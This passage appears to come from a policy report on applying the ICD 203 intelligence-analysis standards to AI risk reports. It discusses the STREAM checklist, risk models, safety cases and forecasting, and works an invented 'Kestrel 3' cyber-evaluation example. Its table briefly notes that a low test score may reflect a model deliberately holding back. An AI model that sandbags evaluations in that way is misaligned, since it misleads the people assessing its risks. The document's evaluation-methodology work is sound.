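Reporting checklists supply the rules on measurement that ICD 203 lacks. McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM in consultation with 23 experts, initially for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Under STREAM, a report should give the number of questions, the exact model version, the safeguards in place, the elicitation methods and the number of runs. It should also compare the model's performance with people's or explain why it doesn't. Such details can change what a score means. OpenAI tested its o3 model on an open-ended version it had made of a published multiple-choice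 test of laboratory protocols. The change may have improved the test, but a reader who knew only the original could easily have misread the result.

STREAM also overlaps with ICD 203. Under STREAM, developers should state in advance which results would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and should report notable disagreements about what the results mean. They should also disclose how long they had to interpret the results before release, which ICD 203 does not require. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three company reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM checklist, partly to learn which items are hard to meet. But STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could follow all of it and still draw a bad conclusion from a bad test.

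A quantitative risk model converts a test result into an estimate of harm. Suppose criminals make 200 to 400 attempts a year to break into hospital computers, and a new AI model would raise their success rate by 1 to 5 percentage points. The result would be 2 to 20 extra break-ins a year. The number of attempts is uncertain by a factor of two and the AI model's effect by a factor of five, so the institute should spend its next month measuring how much the AI model helps real users. ICD 203 requires analysts to explain what makes them uncertain, but a calculation like this also shows which uncertainty matters most.

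The weakness of such models is that guesses can look like data once someone has multiplied them. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes how risk specialists deal with this. An assessor who lacks the knowledge to write "40%" can write "between 25% and 50%", and should add whether the knowledge behind the estimate is strong, moderate or weak. This resembles the distinction between probability and confidence in ICD 203, although risk science grew out of work on subjects such as nuclear power and food safety. AI researchers often give neither a range nor a rating of the knowledge behind it. In the studies of hiring software that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, 75% of results had no estimate of how much they might vary.

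A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants and railways, and UK AISI has worked on ways to write them for AI. The main claim might be that a model will not help a novice make a biological weapon. That claim would rest on smaller ones, each with its own evidence, for example that the model fails the relevant tests and that the testers tried hard enough to elicit its best performance. A reviewer can then challenge a single weak claim. ICD 203 requires a coherent argument but does not give analysts a structure like this for presenting it.

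However, whoever writes a safety case starts with the conclusion that the system is safe. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft when one of them caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A company's safety case for an AI model would have the same weakness, so an institute reviewing one should apply ICD 203's standard on alternatives and ask what else could explain the evidence.

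Scored forecasts address the largest gap in ICD 203, which is that it assigns nobody to check accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts and superforecasters for probabilities on questions with clear deadlines, so it can compare their answers with what happens. An AI institute could put its own questions to such a panel and publish the panel's median beside its own estimate. But a whole panel can be wrong in the same direction. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, years earlier than both the experts and the superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had expected. Officials also can't see from a median what evidence the forecasters relied on.

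None of the four makes the standards unnecessary. An institute could use STREAM to report the test, a risk model or safety case to draw a conclusion from it, and ICD 203's rules to write up that conclusion. Scoring its probabilities against outcomes would later show whether they were accurate.

### One judgment written twice

Suppose an institute has tested Kestrel 3, an invented model, on a replica of a water plant's control system. In the loose style common today, its report might read:

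> Kestrel 3 is a significant advance in cyber capability and could meaningfully help malicious actors target critical infrastructure. Its real-world impact remains uncertain, but we cannot rule out serious harm. Its safeguards appear robust, although determined users may bypass them.

Nothing that happened in the next year could prove this paragraph wrong. A minister who wanted to restrict the model could quote the first sentence, and the company could quote the start of the last one. Under the standards, with the changes suggested in earlier sections, the institute might write:

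> It is very unlikely (10%) that, by the end of 2027, an attack carried out mainly by Kestrel 3 will interrupt a public water supply in this country for more than a day. We multiplied three estimates: a 40% chance that a capable group makes a serious attempt, a 50% chance that it then takes control of at least one plant, and a 50% chance that this interrupts the supply for more than a day. The first is our judgment, based on how criminals have used earlier models. The second rests mainly on our tests, in which Kestrel 3 took control of a replica plant in 12 of 40 attempts. Nobody was defending the replica, and the model's safeguards were off, but a real group could try many plants. The third assumes that operators can switch to manual control in time in half of all cases, which nobody has tested. If they never could, our overall estimate would double to 20%. Real plants may be much harder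 to attack than our replica. In 9 of its 12 successes, the model used the same flaw in an old remote-access program, and we think there is a 40% chance that most plants have already fixed it. If they have, the chance of an interruption is about 3%. If they have not, it is about 15%. A one-month survey of plants would show how common the flaw is. Our testers' individual estimates ranged from 4% to 25%. In May we gave a 3% chance of such an attack with Kestrel 2, and our estimate is higher now because Kestrel 2 succeeded in only 2 of 40 attempts. We would raise it if criminals began selling access to Kestrel 3 without safeguards, and lower it if the survey found that most plants had fixed the flaw. This assessment lapses on 30 June 2027, or earlier if the company releases a new version.

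The second version is several times as long, but a minister in a hurry could read just the first sentence and the one about the survey. The survey may be the most useful thing in the report. It would cost little and would move the estimate to either 3% or 15%. If it showed that the flaw was common, the government could order water companies to fix it, whatever it decided about the model.

The longer version also makes its weaknesses easier to see. The 40% chance of a serious attempt rests on little evidence, and a reader who thinks 80% more realistic can double the final figure to 20%. After an attack, people could argue over whether "carried out mainly by" applies, so the institute should name someone in advance to decide. The estimate could still be badly wrong, and a single outcome could not show that.

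### What to adopt, change and leave out

| Component | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probability terms | **Change:** always print the number, and use only numbers below 1% | Readers often misread the words, and the American scale has no term for very small risks |
| Probability and confidence in separate sentences | **Adopt** | It costs nothing, though it did not end the confusion in the intelligence agencies |
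| Low, moderate and high confidence | **Change:** describe the evidence, the range of opinion and what further testing could change | One label hides which of these is the problem |
| Source descriptors | **Change:** use a checklist such as STREAM for tests, and keep descriptors for secret information and companies' claims | Readers can examine a published test, but not a secret source |
| Source summary statement | **Adopt,** and make it compulsory | It shows when a whole judgment depends on one test |
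| Separating evidence, assumptions and judgments | **Adopt** | Officials often take a test score as proof of real-world danger or safety |
| Analysis of alternatives | **Adopt,** with a probability for each main alternative | A low score can mean low ability, weak elicitation or a model that held back |
| Signs that would change the judgment | **Adopt,** and add an expiry date | Companies can alter a model within days |
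| Explaining changed judgments | **Adopt,** and calculate old and new estimates in the same way | Otherwise a new method can look like a new trend |
| Relevance to the reader | **Adopt,** but leave the choice of policy to officials | Testers who argue for a policy give readers a reason to doubt their results |
| Clear argument | **Adopt** | Busy officials may read only the first sentence |
| Visual information | **Leave out** as a separate standard | Institutes already publish charts, and graders agreed more when researchers dropped this item |
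| Accuracy | **Change:** make someone responsible for scoring every forecast | ICD 203 encourages clear forecasts, but nobody has to check them |
| ODNI's rating scale | **Leave out,** and have an independent colleague write comments | Single graders often disagree, and grades can reward the appearance of rigor |
| Structured techniques | **Change:** list the hypotheses and average independent estimates, but don't score a matrix | Averaging has the best evidence, while analysis of competing hypotheses did not improve accuracy in trials |
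| Line-by-line agreement between agencies | **Leave out** for reports on single models, and print dissents | It takes too long |
| Ombudsman | **Adopt,** with a direct line to the legislature | Writing rules cannot stop an official from changing or blocking a report |
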